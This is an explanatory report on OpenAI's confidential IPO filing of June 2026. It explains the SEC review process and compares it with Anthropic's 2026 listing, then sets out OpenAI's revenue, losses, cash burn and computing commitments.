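# OpenAI's confidential IPO filing of June 2026

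## OpenAI and the road to a public offering

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release in late 2022 started the AI boom. On June 8, 2026, it announced that it had filed confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Investors had last valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in an April interview that this value would place it among the 15 biggest companies in the S&P 500 index, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). By the start of December, OpenAI had postponed the offering to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

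OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research group, with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors had pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 that business has been a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. Any IPO would therefore sell shares in the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation owns shares in that business but issues none itself.

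When it announced its March 2026 funding round, OpenAI (2026) reported revenue of $2 billion a month and more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, including over 50 million paying subscribers. Outsiders cannot check these figures against audited accounts until OpenAI publishes a prospectus.

### How an IPO works

OpenAI has sold many shares as a private company. US law requires a company to register an offer of shares with the SEC unless an exemption applies. Private funding rounds rely on exemptions, and the common ones depend on whether the buyer is an "accredited investor". Registration allows a company to sell to other investors too. According to the SEC's glossary (2024), an individual can qualify as accredited with an income above $200,000 in each of the last two years or a net worth above $1 million.

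To register, the company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, the document investors are supposed to base their decision on. It contains the accounts, the risks as management sees them, the intended use of the money and the terms of the shares. The SEC's staff check whether the disclosure is complete and clear and send back comments, which often lead to revisions. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains that the staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. Once the company has answered the comments, the staff declare the statement "effective" and the sale can go ahead.

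Investment banks, called underwriters in this role, manage the sale. They usually buy the whole issue from the company and resell it to the public, so they carry the risk of unsold shares, according to the brokerage SoFi. Before that, they take the company's managers on a "roadshow" of one or two weeks to present the business to large investors, as described in InvestorPlace's *How an IPO Works*. The investors tell the banks how many shares they would want and at what price. These answers make up the order book, which the banks use to work out a price range and then, usually on the night before trading starts, a final price. Sources differ slightly on who makes the final decision. According to Renaissance Capital's *Offering Price*, the lead bank sets the price and the company approves it, while the SEC's staff write that the company ultimately decides.

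The company and its banks want slightly different things. A higher offering price raises more money for the company and earns more for the banks, whose fee is typically a percentage of that price. But the banks also have to please the clients who buy the shares, and those clients like the price to jump on the first day. A hypothetical company that sells 100 million shares at $50 raises $5 billion before fees. If the shares close at $65 that day, the first buyers are $1.5 billion ahead, and the company might have raised some of that money itself by charging more.

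Who receives the money also depends on whose shares are sold. Suppose the imaginary company had 900 million shares before its IPO and created the 100 million it sold. The company would receive the $5 billion. There would now be a billion shares, so an early backer who had owned 9% of the company would own 8.1%, which is called dilution. Suppose instead that early backers sold 100 million shares they already held. They would receive the $5 billion, the company would receive nothing and no other holder's percentage would change. A company that wants a listing to pay for computing therefore raises money only from the new shares. Most large IPOs consist only of new shares, according to the SEC, though some mix the two. The cover of the prospectus shows how many shares existing holders are selling.

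On the first day of trading, usually only the shares sold in the IPO can change hands. Founders, staff and early investors have typically agreed not to sell for a set period, most often 180 days, known as a "lock-up". The limited supply can push the price up in the first weeks, and the underwriters may buy shares to stop it falling far below the offering price. When the lock-up ends, a large block of stock can reach the market at once. OpenAI's block would be very large, because existing holders own so much of the company. When it reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the business, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%.

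Once public, OpenAI must publish quarterly and annual accounts. Newly public companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion get several years of lighter rules, but OpenAI takes in more than that in a month. It would therefore have to give shareholders an advisory vote on executives' pay and include three years of audited accounts in its prospectus, where a smaller company may include two. Its auditors would also have to assess its internal financial controls, although a new public company has up to two years before that duty starts.

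### Selling shares while private

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a tender offer, an organised purchase of existing shares that lets employees sell stock while the company stays private. Current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock to Thrive Capital, SoftBank, T. Rowe Price and other investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in a funding round earlier that year. The figures come from one unnamed person familiar with the deal, cited in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025). OpenAI declined to comment.

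The sale was open only to people who had held their shares for more than two years, according to Newsio (2025), which counted it as OpenAI's second major tender offer in less than a year. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025) reported that the company had been willing to let them sell up to $10.3 billion in shares. Ghaffary's source suggested that the shortfall could be a sign of staff confidence. The totals do not show why anybody kept their shares.

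OpenAI had also raised $6.6 billion for itself in a 2024 funding round that valued it at $157 billion, and the two deals are easy to confuse. The money from the 2025 deal went to employees, so none of it paid for computing, but it may have helped OpenAI keep researchers whom Meta was trying to hire with nine-figure pay packages. Regular tender offers also remove one of the usual reasons for an IPO, since staff can sell their shares without one.

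### Pre-money and post-money valuation

News reports from the spring of 2026 give two different values for OpenAI, $730 billion and $852 billion, and both are correct. The first is a pre-money valuation, the value that investors put on the company before adding their own cash. A post-money valuation includes the cash:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

In *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 27, 2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with more investors expected to join. By March 31 the total had reached $122 billion, which raised the post-money valuation to $852 billion and gave the new investors about 14% of the company (122/852).

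OpenAI's valuation rose 46% between the tender offer of October 2025 and the funding round of early 2026, from $500 billion to $730 billion pre-money. Using the post-money valuation of $852 billion would overstate the rise at 70%, because that figure includes the $122 billion raised in the round. The tender offer added no cash to the company, so the pre-money figure is the fair comparison.

The $852 billion valuation also includes money that OpenAI did not yet have. OpenAI called the funding "committed capital", and $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

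### From October 2025 to May 2026

Altman first publicly raised the possibility of an IPO on October 28, 2025, the day OpenAI completed its reorganisation. On a livestream, he called an IPO "the most likely path for us, given the capital needs that we'll have".

Within two days, *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (Reuters, 2025) reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. The company was considering filing as soon as the second half of 2026 and had discussed raising $60 billion at the low end, a very large sum for an IPO but only about 6% of a $1 trillion valuation. Friar had told associates that the company was aiming to list in 2027, while some advisers expected a listing around the end of 2026. The sources warned that the talks were early and that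 the figures and timing could change. A spokesperson said that an IPO was "not our focus, so we could not possibly have set a date".

Altman was just as dismissive on a podcast a few days later. He said there was no date and no board decision, but "I assume it will happen someday" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public*). None of this contradicts Reuters, whose sources had described preparations but no decision. In December Altman said he was "0%" excited about running a public company. He added that OpenAI needed lots of capital and would at some point outgrow the limits on private shareholders (Fortune, 2025).

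The expected date then moved earlier. On January 29, 2026, the Wall Street Journal, again citing unnamed people, reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter of the year and had begun informal talks with banks. *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (Nolan, 2026) relays from the Journal that one motive was to list before Anthropic, the rival that former OpenAI leaders founded in 2021. Another was that the market was reopening to new listings after a slow spell. The Journal also named two recent hires, Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer and Cynthia Gaylor as a finance executive in charge of investor relations, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team* repeats the names. These hires are firmer evidence of a planned listing than a target date from an anonymous source, though a private company with as many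 shareholders as OpenAI could want both posts anyway.

Friar gave no timetable in the April interview but said, "I want us to be ready." Friar said OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance by measuring revenue the way a listed company must report it.

On May 18 OpenAI won the court case in which Musk had tried to undo its conversion to a for-profit business. Two days later several news organisations, the Journal again first, reported that a filing was near. Shetti and Biswas (2026), in *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing*, wrote for Reuters that OpenAI wanted to go public as early as September and was drafting a prospectus with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) cited a person who spoke of a debut in the fall and a filing perhaps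 as soon as that Friday, May 22. For the New York Times, Isaac and Metz, in *Maker of ChatGPT chatbot, OpenAI, prepares to file to go public*, cited two people, who added that OpenAI was watching the stock market closely and that the timing was not settled.

Reuters and Bloomberg each relied on a single unnamed person, possibly the same one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI said only that it regularly evaluated "a range of strategic options". The reports were right that a filing was close, but few of their other claims that can be checked proved correct. September passed without a listing, and by December 2026 the listing was expected in the first half of 2027, again in the year Friar had reportedly given associates in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic disclosed its own move toward an IPO on June 1, a week before OpenAI's announcement.

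## What a confidential filing is, and what OpenAI announced

In a confidential filing, a company sends the SEC a draft S-1 for review without publishing it. Technically, the company "submits" the draft and "files" only the public version. According to Cooley PubCo (2017), a law firm's blog on securities rules, a draft needs no signatures from officers or directors and no consent from the auditors. The public S-1 needs both, and the people who sign it can be liable to investors for serious errors.

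Submitting a draft does not commit a company to an offering. The company can revise the draft for months or drop the plan, and if it drops the plan, it may never have to disclose the draft's contents (Cooley PubCo, 2025). Global Relay's *SEC grants additional accommodations for draft registration statements* quotes Cicely LaMothe, then acting head of the SEC division that reviews filings, as saying that nonpublic review gives companies more flexibility to "explore and plan public offerings". Nobody can buy shares in the offering until the S-1 is public, the SEC has declared it effective and the shares have a price.

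A draft S-1 does not have to lead to an IPO. Some companies use one to prepare for a direct listing, in which shares start trading on an exchange without banks first buying and reselling them. The sellers are usually existing shareholders, so the company typically raises no money.

### The SEC's procedure

Congress introduced confidential review in 2012 for "emerging growth companies", newly public companies with revenue below $1.235 billion. OpenAI is too large to qualify, but it can use a second route, which the SEC's staff opened to all companies in July 2017. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) sets out the terms, and in it the staff reserved the power to limit or end the practice.

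The draft should be substantially complete, but the company may leave out financial information that it reasonably expects not to need when it files publicly. For example, a company that submits a draft in June 2026 and expects to publish its S-1 in the spring of 2027 could leave out its 2023 accounts, because the three years of audited accounts it needs would by then be 2024 to 2026.

The company promises in a cover letter to publish the S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before any roadshow. Until then, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the drafts stay off EDGAR, the SEC's public database. The SEC keeps them confidential as far as the law allows, citing the freedom-of-information exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information.

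SEC lawyers and accountants who specialise in the company's industry review the draft. They may examine the whole document, only the accounts or a particular issue, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019). They usually comment in writing and may ask for background information, a rewrite or extra disclosure, according to a shorter SEC guide. The company answers each comment by letter and amends the draft where necessary, which can lead to another round of comments. It can also ask the staff to reconsider a comment.

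Deloitte's *Proxy/Registration Statement Filing and Review Process* says the first comments usually arrive within 27 days and later rounds within about two weeks. Deloitte was describing mergers with listed shell companies, so the figures are only a rough guide to an IPO. At that pace, OpenAI would have received its first comments by early July.

The company can talk to large investors before the review ends. Under Rule 163B, which the SEC adopted in 2019, any company may privately ask large institutions, such as pension funds and asset managers, whether a possible offering would interest them. Bankers call this "testing the waters". The company can do it before or after filing and does not have to announce it, so a lack of public activity is poor evidence that it has stopped preparing.

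The 15 days between publication and the roadshow give investors time to read the S-1 before the managers start promoting the shares. If there is no roadshow, the company must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before its requested effective date. After the last round of comments, the company asks the SEC staff to declare the S-1 effective, and the staff post a notice on EDGAR. The SEC publishes its comments and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the S-1 takes effect.

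Recent rule changes have made little difference to a company in OpenAI's position. In March 2025 the SEC staff extended nonpublic review to more kinds of filing. A first draft may now leave out the underwriters' names, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses SEC Expansion of Nonpublic Review Accommodations for Registration Statements* (2025) explains that the IPO procedure otherwise stayed the same, including the 15-day requirement.

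The SEC proposed a larger reform on May 19, 2026, which includes changes to Form S-1, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes Registered Offering Reform* (2026). It would also let nearly every public company use "shelf registration", which means registering shares once and selling them in portions later. That would help OpenAI raise money after a listing. The reform was still a proposal in June, with comments due by July 27, as Dunshee (2026) wrote for the law firm Cooley. SEC staff were still using the 15-day period in September, when they extended nonpublic review to some issuers of asset-backed securities, according to Deloitte's *SEC Extends Draft Registration Statement Accommodations to Certain Issuers of Asset-Backed Securities* (2026).

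### Anthropic's 170 days

Anthropic completed the whole procedure in 2026 and announced each main step.

| Date in 2026 | Days since June 1 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | 0 | Anthropic submits a draft S-1 confidentially |
| October 26 | 147 | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly, without a number of shares or a price range |
| November 10 | 162 | The roadshow opens, with 825 million shares on offer at $70 to $78 |
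| November 18 | 170 | The SEC declares the S-1 effective, and Anthropic prices 980 million shares at $83 |
| November 19 | 171 | Expected first day of trading on Nasdaq |
| November 20 | 172 | Expected closing of the sale |

The confidential stage lasted 147 of the 170 days before pricing. Investors then had 23 days to read the S-1 before the shares were priced. Anthropic opened the roadshow 15 days after publication, the earliest date the rule allowed.

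The SEC's review may have taken less than the 147 days, since Anthropic could have finished it earlier and waited for a better market or newer accounts. The SEC's comment letters should show how many rounds of comments there were, but the SEC cannot release them before mid-December.

The age of the accounts also affected the timing. FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?*, a forecast written after the public filing, concluded that Anthropic's accounts to June 30 would become too old to use for a sale on November 12, so Anthropic would need to add third-quarter figures and could realistically price the shares on November 18 or 19 at the earliest. Anthropic priced them on November 18. OpenAI will also have to update its accounts, because any in a draft submitted by early June are now too old.

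Even a public S-1 leaves the main terms of the sale open. When Anthropic published its S-1, it had not settled the number of shares or the price range (Anthropic, 2026). At the start of the roadshow, it planned to sell about 801 million shares itself, and existing holders planned to sell another 24 million (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later, it had added 155 million shares to the number it was selling itself and set a price $5 above the top of the range (Anthropic, 2026).

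### The statement of June 8

OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) consists of a four-sentence paragraph and a legal notice. It opens with "We recently submitted a confidential S-1." OpenAI made the announcement on June 8 and did not say how much earlier it had submitted the draft. It did not use the words "initial public offering", whereas Anthropic had announced a draft "for a proposed initial public offering of our common stock". OpenAI's wording could also describe a direct listing, but the press took it to mean an IPO. An IPO is more likely, since Altman had tied one to the company's need for capital.

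OpenAI went on, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it". A company does not have to announce a confidential submission. The SEC's promise of confidentiality covers its own handling of the draft, but the bankers, lawyers and accountants who work on an S-1 can still talk to reporters. Some people had already talked to reporters in May, when several news organisations reported that a filing was close. If OpenAI's explanation is accurate, the timing of the announcement is not evidence that the company was nearly ready to list.

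OpenAI had not decided when to list and wrote that "it may be a while", because it wanted to do things that were "likely easier as a private company". It did not say what those things were. SiliconANGLE's report that day, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026), changed "a while" to "a few months", which is more precise than anything OpenAI wrote.

In the last sentence of its announcement, OpenAI called the choice "a complicated set of tradeoffs" and wrote that the submission "gives us the option to go public sooner if that ends up being best". Anthropic had also written of an "option to go public" after the SEC's review, and had said its IPO would depend on market conditions and other factors. The option lets a company finish the slow part of the process confidentially and then move quickly. If OpenAI had settled all the SEC's comments and updated its accounts, it would go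 from a public S-1 to a final price in just over three weeks at Anthropic's pace.

The legal notice explains why OpenAI published so little. US law forbids a company from offering shares to the public before it has filed a registration statement, and a confidential draft does not count as filed. Regulators interpret "offer" broadly, so even publicity that raises interest in the shares can break the law. Both companies relied on Rule 135, under which a short notice about a planned offering does not count as an offer.

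The notice must include a statement that it is not an offer, and the rest of its content has to come from a fixed list. According to eCFR's *Notice of proposed registered offerings*, a continuously updated online copy of the rule, a company may give:

- its name
- the type, number and basic terms of the shares
- how many shares existing holders would sell
- the expected timing
- a brief account of the manner and purpose of the offering, without naming the underwriters
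- whether it is aiming the offering at a particular class of buyers
- any legal wording that other authorities require

OpenAI could therefore have published a share count, a target date or a purpose for the money if it had settled them. It chose to write only about timing, along with a remark about tradeoffs that is only loosely related. The rules barred it from naming its banks in this notice, so their absence is no evidence against the press reports that named them. Anthropic also left out its banks in June, then named Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in October, once its S-1 was public and looser rules applied.

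Rule 135 also allows a company to publish a second notice to correct inaccurate reports about the offering. The company has no duty to do so, and its silence about a report does not mean the report is accurate.

### What the press added

Bloomberg's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a listing as soon as the fall. It cited people familiar with the matter and warned that the plan could change. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* credits Bloomberg for the same details, and SiliconANGLE used the word "reportedly" when naming the banks, so neither independently confirms the report.

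Reuters had named the same two banks in May, so that detail is fairly well supported. The autumn date had weaker support, because Bloomberg had reported it before OpenAI wrote that a listing might be "a while" away. The June article repeated what its sources "have said" and didn't indicate that they had spoken again since the announcement. No listing followed in the autumn. A public S-1 would show which banks are leading the offering, because the cover of the prospectus names the lead underwriters.

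Axios also reported that OpenAI was working towards another tender offer. SiliconANGLE wrote that employees would be able to sell shares at the current valuation. It cited an unnamed source who had told CNN that the sale would ease some of the near-term pressure for liquidity. OpenAI did not mention a tender offer in its statement.

### What remains secret

While OpenAI's draft is confidential, outsiders have no audited accounts and no official list of the risks its managers see. They also don't know how many classes of shares OpenAI plans, how many votes each would carry, or the size and price of the offering. OpenAI may not have set the size and price yet. Anthropic had not set its own 147 days after its submission.

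Anthropic's S-1 shows how much such a document can reveal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) found that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. He also concluded that a special class of shares would let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), an article by the news agency AFP, reports that the risks for investors included the company's conflict with the Trump administration and AI systems that act on their own.

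Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told Axios in June that OpenAI could benefit if Anthropic published first, because OpenAI could study Anthropic's disclosures and adjust its own. OpenAI has been able to do this since October 26, while Anthropic still cannot read OpenAI's draft. If OpenAI goes ahead with an IPO, it will have to publish its earlier drafts along with the S-1, so readers will be able to see what it changed.

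## Why OpenAI needs outside capital

OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, and another $40 billion more in 2027. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) attributed the forecast on December 1 to unnamed people familiar with the company's finances. Investors or lenders have to cover the gap, and an IPO is one way to reach them.

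### Revenue, losses and cash burn

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked a week after the company announced its filing. Ed Zitron, a technology writer and critic of OpenAI, published the main figures. Zitron (2026) writes in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the Financial Times verified the documents. The newspaper reported the same totals of $34 billion in spending and $13 billion in revenue, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

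OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, and the costs of running the business exceeded it by $20.92 billion (the operating loss). The net loss, which also counts interest and changes in the value of financial contracts, was $38.5 billion. It was larger than the operating loss mainly because of a $41.55 billion charge on investors' rights to convert into shares or buy them. When such rights become more valuable, accounting rules treat the increase as a loss to the company, although no cash leaves it. The charge is larger than the net loss because $21.8 billion of the total loss was assigned to other owners of the business.

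OpenAI burned only about $8 billion of cash that year, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Cash burn, which determines when a company needs new money, can be much smaller than an operating loss. Shares given to staff count as a cost but use no cash, and a company may use a service long before it pays the bill. At the end of 2025, OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion. Burn can also exceed the loss if a company buys equipment or pays suppliers in advance.

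Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. In October 2026, OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, or roughly $4.2 billion a month. This was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Quarterly revenue was rising at the time, so a change of method seems likelier than lost sales, but in either case an annualised figure is a weak basis for valuing a company.

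News reports also give two figures for OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion. The smaller figure is an "adjusted" loss that excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese article based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The Financial Times's larger figure includes that pay.

Future spending commitments are promises to buy something later. They do not count as costs until the company uses what it ordered, so they can be far larger than any reported loss. The table gives a recent figure for each measure.

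| Measure | OpenAI's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Investor documents, reported by the Wall Street Journal |
| Annualised revenue | About $50 billion, October 2026 | Company figure, reported by the Financial Times |
| Operating loss | About $13.5 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Financial Times report, December 1 |
| Net loss | $38.5 billion, 2025 | Leaked audited accounts |
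| Cash burn | $45 billion, forecast for 2026 | Unnamed people, cited by The Information |
| Planned computing and infrastructure | About $856 billion, 2026 to 2030 | Company presentation from July, reported by the Financial Times |

OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, 80% more than the $25 billion it forecast in February. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so most of the expected burn falls later in the year. Revenue has also beaten an earlier forecast, by about 16%, and OpenAI expects it to reach $35 billion in 2026, including nearly $13 billion in the fourth quarter, and $105 billion in 2027. According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors the same forecast. The quarterly figures imply first-quarter revenue of between $5 billion and $6 billion, which fits the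 $2 billion a month that OpenAI announced in March.

### The March 2026 round

Investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in March. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg. The other $12 billion came from Microsoft, about two dozen investment firms, and individuals, who invested more than $3 billion through banks, according to OpenAI. Amazon and Nvidia, which promised about two-thirds of the total, also supply OpenAI with computing power.

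Amazon had to pay $15 billion of its share on March 31 and the other $35 billion later, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Its quarterly report, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), records that it paid the $15 billion in the first quarter. OpenAI's announcement gave no payment dates for the other investors, so it does not show how much of the $122 billion arrived at once.

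The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), allowed for three ways of releasing the $35 billion before a listing:

- Amazon could buy some or all of the remaining shares whenever it chose.
- If OpenAI reached a milestone, which Amazon redacted from the published contract, Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares within five business days.
- If OpenAI gave notice of a listing, Amazon had to buy them four weeks after the notice or five business days after the public S-1, whichever was later.

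OpenAI could give that notice only after filing an S-1 confidentially. The June filing therefore made the third route available, but payment also required a public S-1. The commitment would have ended if none of this had happened by the end of 2028, or if the two companies had terminated their separate collaboration agreement.

Amazon still paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion between the end of June and the beginning of August, according to *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026). OpenAI had not published an S-1, so either it had reached the milestone or Amazon had chosen to pay early. The two separate payments suggest that Amazon chose to pay early, since reaching the milestone would have required it to buy everything at once. But Amazon also redacted part of that clause, and the contract allowed a partial purchase while regulatory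 approval was pending.

Press reports had linked the milestone to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that matches human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that end when it reaches AGI, and GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* took this as a sign that the milestone was something else. But his remark does not rule out a deal that pays out when OpenAI reaches AGI.

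When OpenAI announced its filing on June 8, it was still waiting for at least $21.3 billion from Amazon, and a listing was one way to secure it. OpenAI had received the money by August, so it no longer needed a listing for that purpose.

### Computing commitments

Most of the money will go on computing. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on it by 2030, and presented this as a more moderate plan. In July, a presentation it had prepared for a computing deal put the cost of computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. That is 43% more, though Stan notes that the July figure may cover more kinds of spending, which could explain part of the increase. The Information gives a third figure, about $750 billion for computing deals up to 2030,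 which 杨 says only is from earlier in the year.

These totals are plans, and OpenAI could presumably still change some of them, but it has less freedom over spending it has already contracted for. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. In February it extended its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, by $100 billion over eight years. These commitments total $388 billion, but some of the AWS spending will fall after 2030, so the total can't be treated as a share of the $856 billion.

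Between May and July, OpenAI lowered its forecast of total cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion, while its computing plans grew. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction. A partner can build a data centre with its own or borrowed money, and OpenAI then pays for the capacity over several years. The forecast also depends on revenue reaching $350 billion in 2030, ten times the figure expected for 2026. If 2030 revenue were 10% lower and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would need another $35 billion that year.

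### How long the money lasts

OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, according to 杨. A rough estimate of how long this will last needs a few assumptions:

- OpenAI had exactly $100 billion on September 30 and raises nothing more.
- It burns $13.8 billion in the fourth quarter. This is the $45 billion forecast for 2026 minus the $3.7 billion from the first quarter, divided equally among the other three quarters.
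- It burns $40 billion in 2027, as forecast.
- July's total of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030 still holds. Subtracting $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion, or about $64 billion a year from 2028.

OpenAI would then have $86 billion at the end of 2026 and $46 billion at the end of 2027, and would run out of cash in September 2028. If the calculation instead starts with the $122 billion from the March round and ignores the cash OpenAI already had, it would run out in August 2028.

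Slower growth would shorten this considerably. Revenue has to grow by about 30% every quarter to go from $13 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 to $105 billion for the whole of 2027. If it grew by 12% a quarter instead, annual revenue would double to about $70 billion, which is $35 billion less than forecast. The effect on burn depends on how much spending OpenAI could avoid. Serving customers cost it 57 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, so lower costs might offset about half of the shortfall, unless it had already committed to paying for the computing.

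| Revenue and spending in 2027 | Burn in 2027 | Cash at end of 2027 | Cash runs out if burn rises by $24 billion in 2028 | Cash runs out if burn stays at its 2027 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $105 billion, spending as forecast | $40 billion | $46 billion | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Revenue of $70 billion, half the shortfall saved | $57.5 billion | $29 billion | May 2028 | June 2028 |
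| Revenue of $70 billion, nothing saved | $75 billion | $11 billion | February 2028 | February 2028 |

The $24 billion increase is the rise from $40 billion to $64 billion in OpenAI's own forecasts. These dates are probably a little early, since OpenAI had more than $100 billion. But the forecast of cash burn for 2026 rose by $20 billion in ten months, and another increase of that size would move the dates several months earlier.

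If OpenAI wanted to keep enough cash for the whole of 2028, it would need new money by about July 2027, even if its own forecast proved correct. In June 2026 it had enough cash for the next year but not for its plans beyond 2027, which helps explain how it could file then and still wait to go public despite its large losses.

### Alternatives to an IPO

OpenAI could keep selling shares privately. The March round was larger than any IPO in history, including Anthropic's. Private investors can also agree to terms that would be hard to offer the public, such as Amazon's conditional payments. But few investors can invest $30 billion, and the largest already own shares. In December, OpenAI was still trying to complete a private round of $20 billion, which would cover less than four months of cash burn at the 2028 rate.

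Borrowing would not dilute existing shareholders, but OpenAI would have to pay interest whether or not its forecasts came true. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, according to the Financial Times report that Dina relays. If OpenAI borrowed $40 billion to cover its 2027 burn at a hypothetical interest rate of 10%, it would owe $4 billion a year in interest. OpenAI still plans to use debt markets. In March it also had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion, enough to cover only about six weeks of the burn forecast for 2027.

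Suppliers can help by investing in OpenAI or by paying for data centres themselves. Amazon promised to invest $50 billion on the same day that OpenAI agreed to buy $100 billion of extra cloud services from it. If those purchases are spread evenly over eight years, they cost $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's investment could pay for the first four years. OpenAI gets computing without having to find all the cash first, and Amazon gets a large customer for its AI chip, Trainium. The arrangement also makes OpenAI more dependent on its suppliers. OpenAI spent $17.2 billion with Microsoft in 2025, half of its total costs. If a supplier pays for a data centre that OpenAI has promised to use, OpenAI's payments are much like loan repayments.

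OpenAI could also spend less. Research and development was its largest cost in 2025, at $19.18 billion, and $10.59 billion of that went to Microsoft, most likely for training models, according to Zitron. Even without any research, OpenAI would have made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion. To break even, it would also have had to cut marketing or the cost of running its products, for example by limiting free use of ChatGPT. It could postpone its custom chip, code-named Jalapeno, or its planned consumer device. Stopping research on new models would be much riskier, since customers can switch to a competitor with a better model.

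### Whether growth justifies the spending

OpenAI's main argument is that computing pays for itself. Its March announcement described a cycle in which more computing produces better models, better models make better products, and the extra revenue pays for more computing. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, it was nearly triple the year-earlier figure and almost 50% above the previous quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). President Greg Brockman said that OpenAI's business with companies doubled in that quarter and now brings in more than half of revenue.

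OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also fell from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. Much of its research spending is meant to produce future models, so current revenue doesn't fully measure the return on it. If the forecast of $350 billion in revenue for 2030 is even roughly right, burning $278 billion along the way could be a good investment.

The same quarterly figures also support the case against. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by about $3.3 billion while adjusted operating costs rose by about $4.1 billion, or about $1.25 of extra costs for each extra dollar of revenue. If that ratio holds, the total loss will keep growing, though the loss per dollar of revenue may fall for a while.

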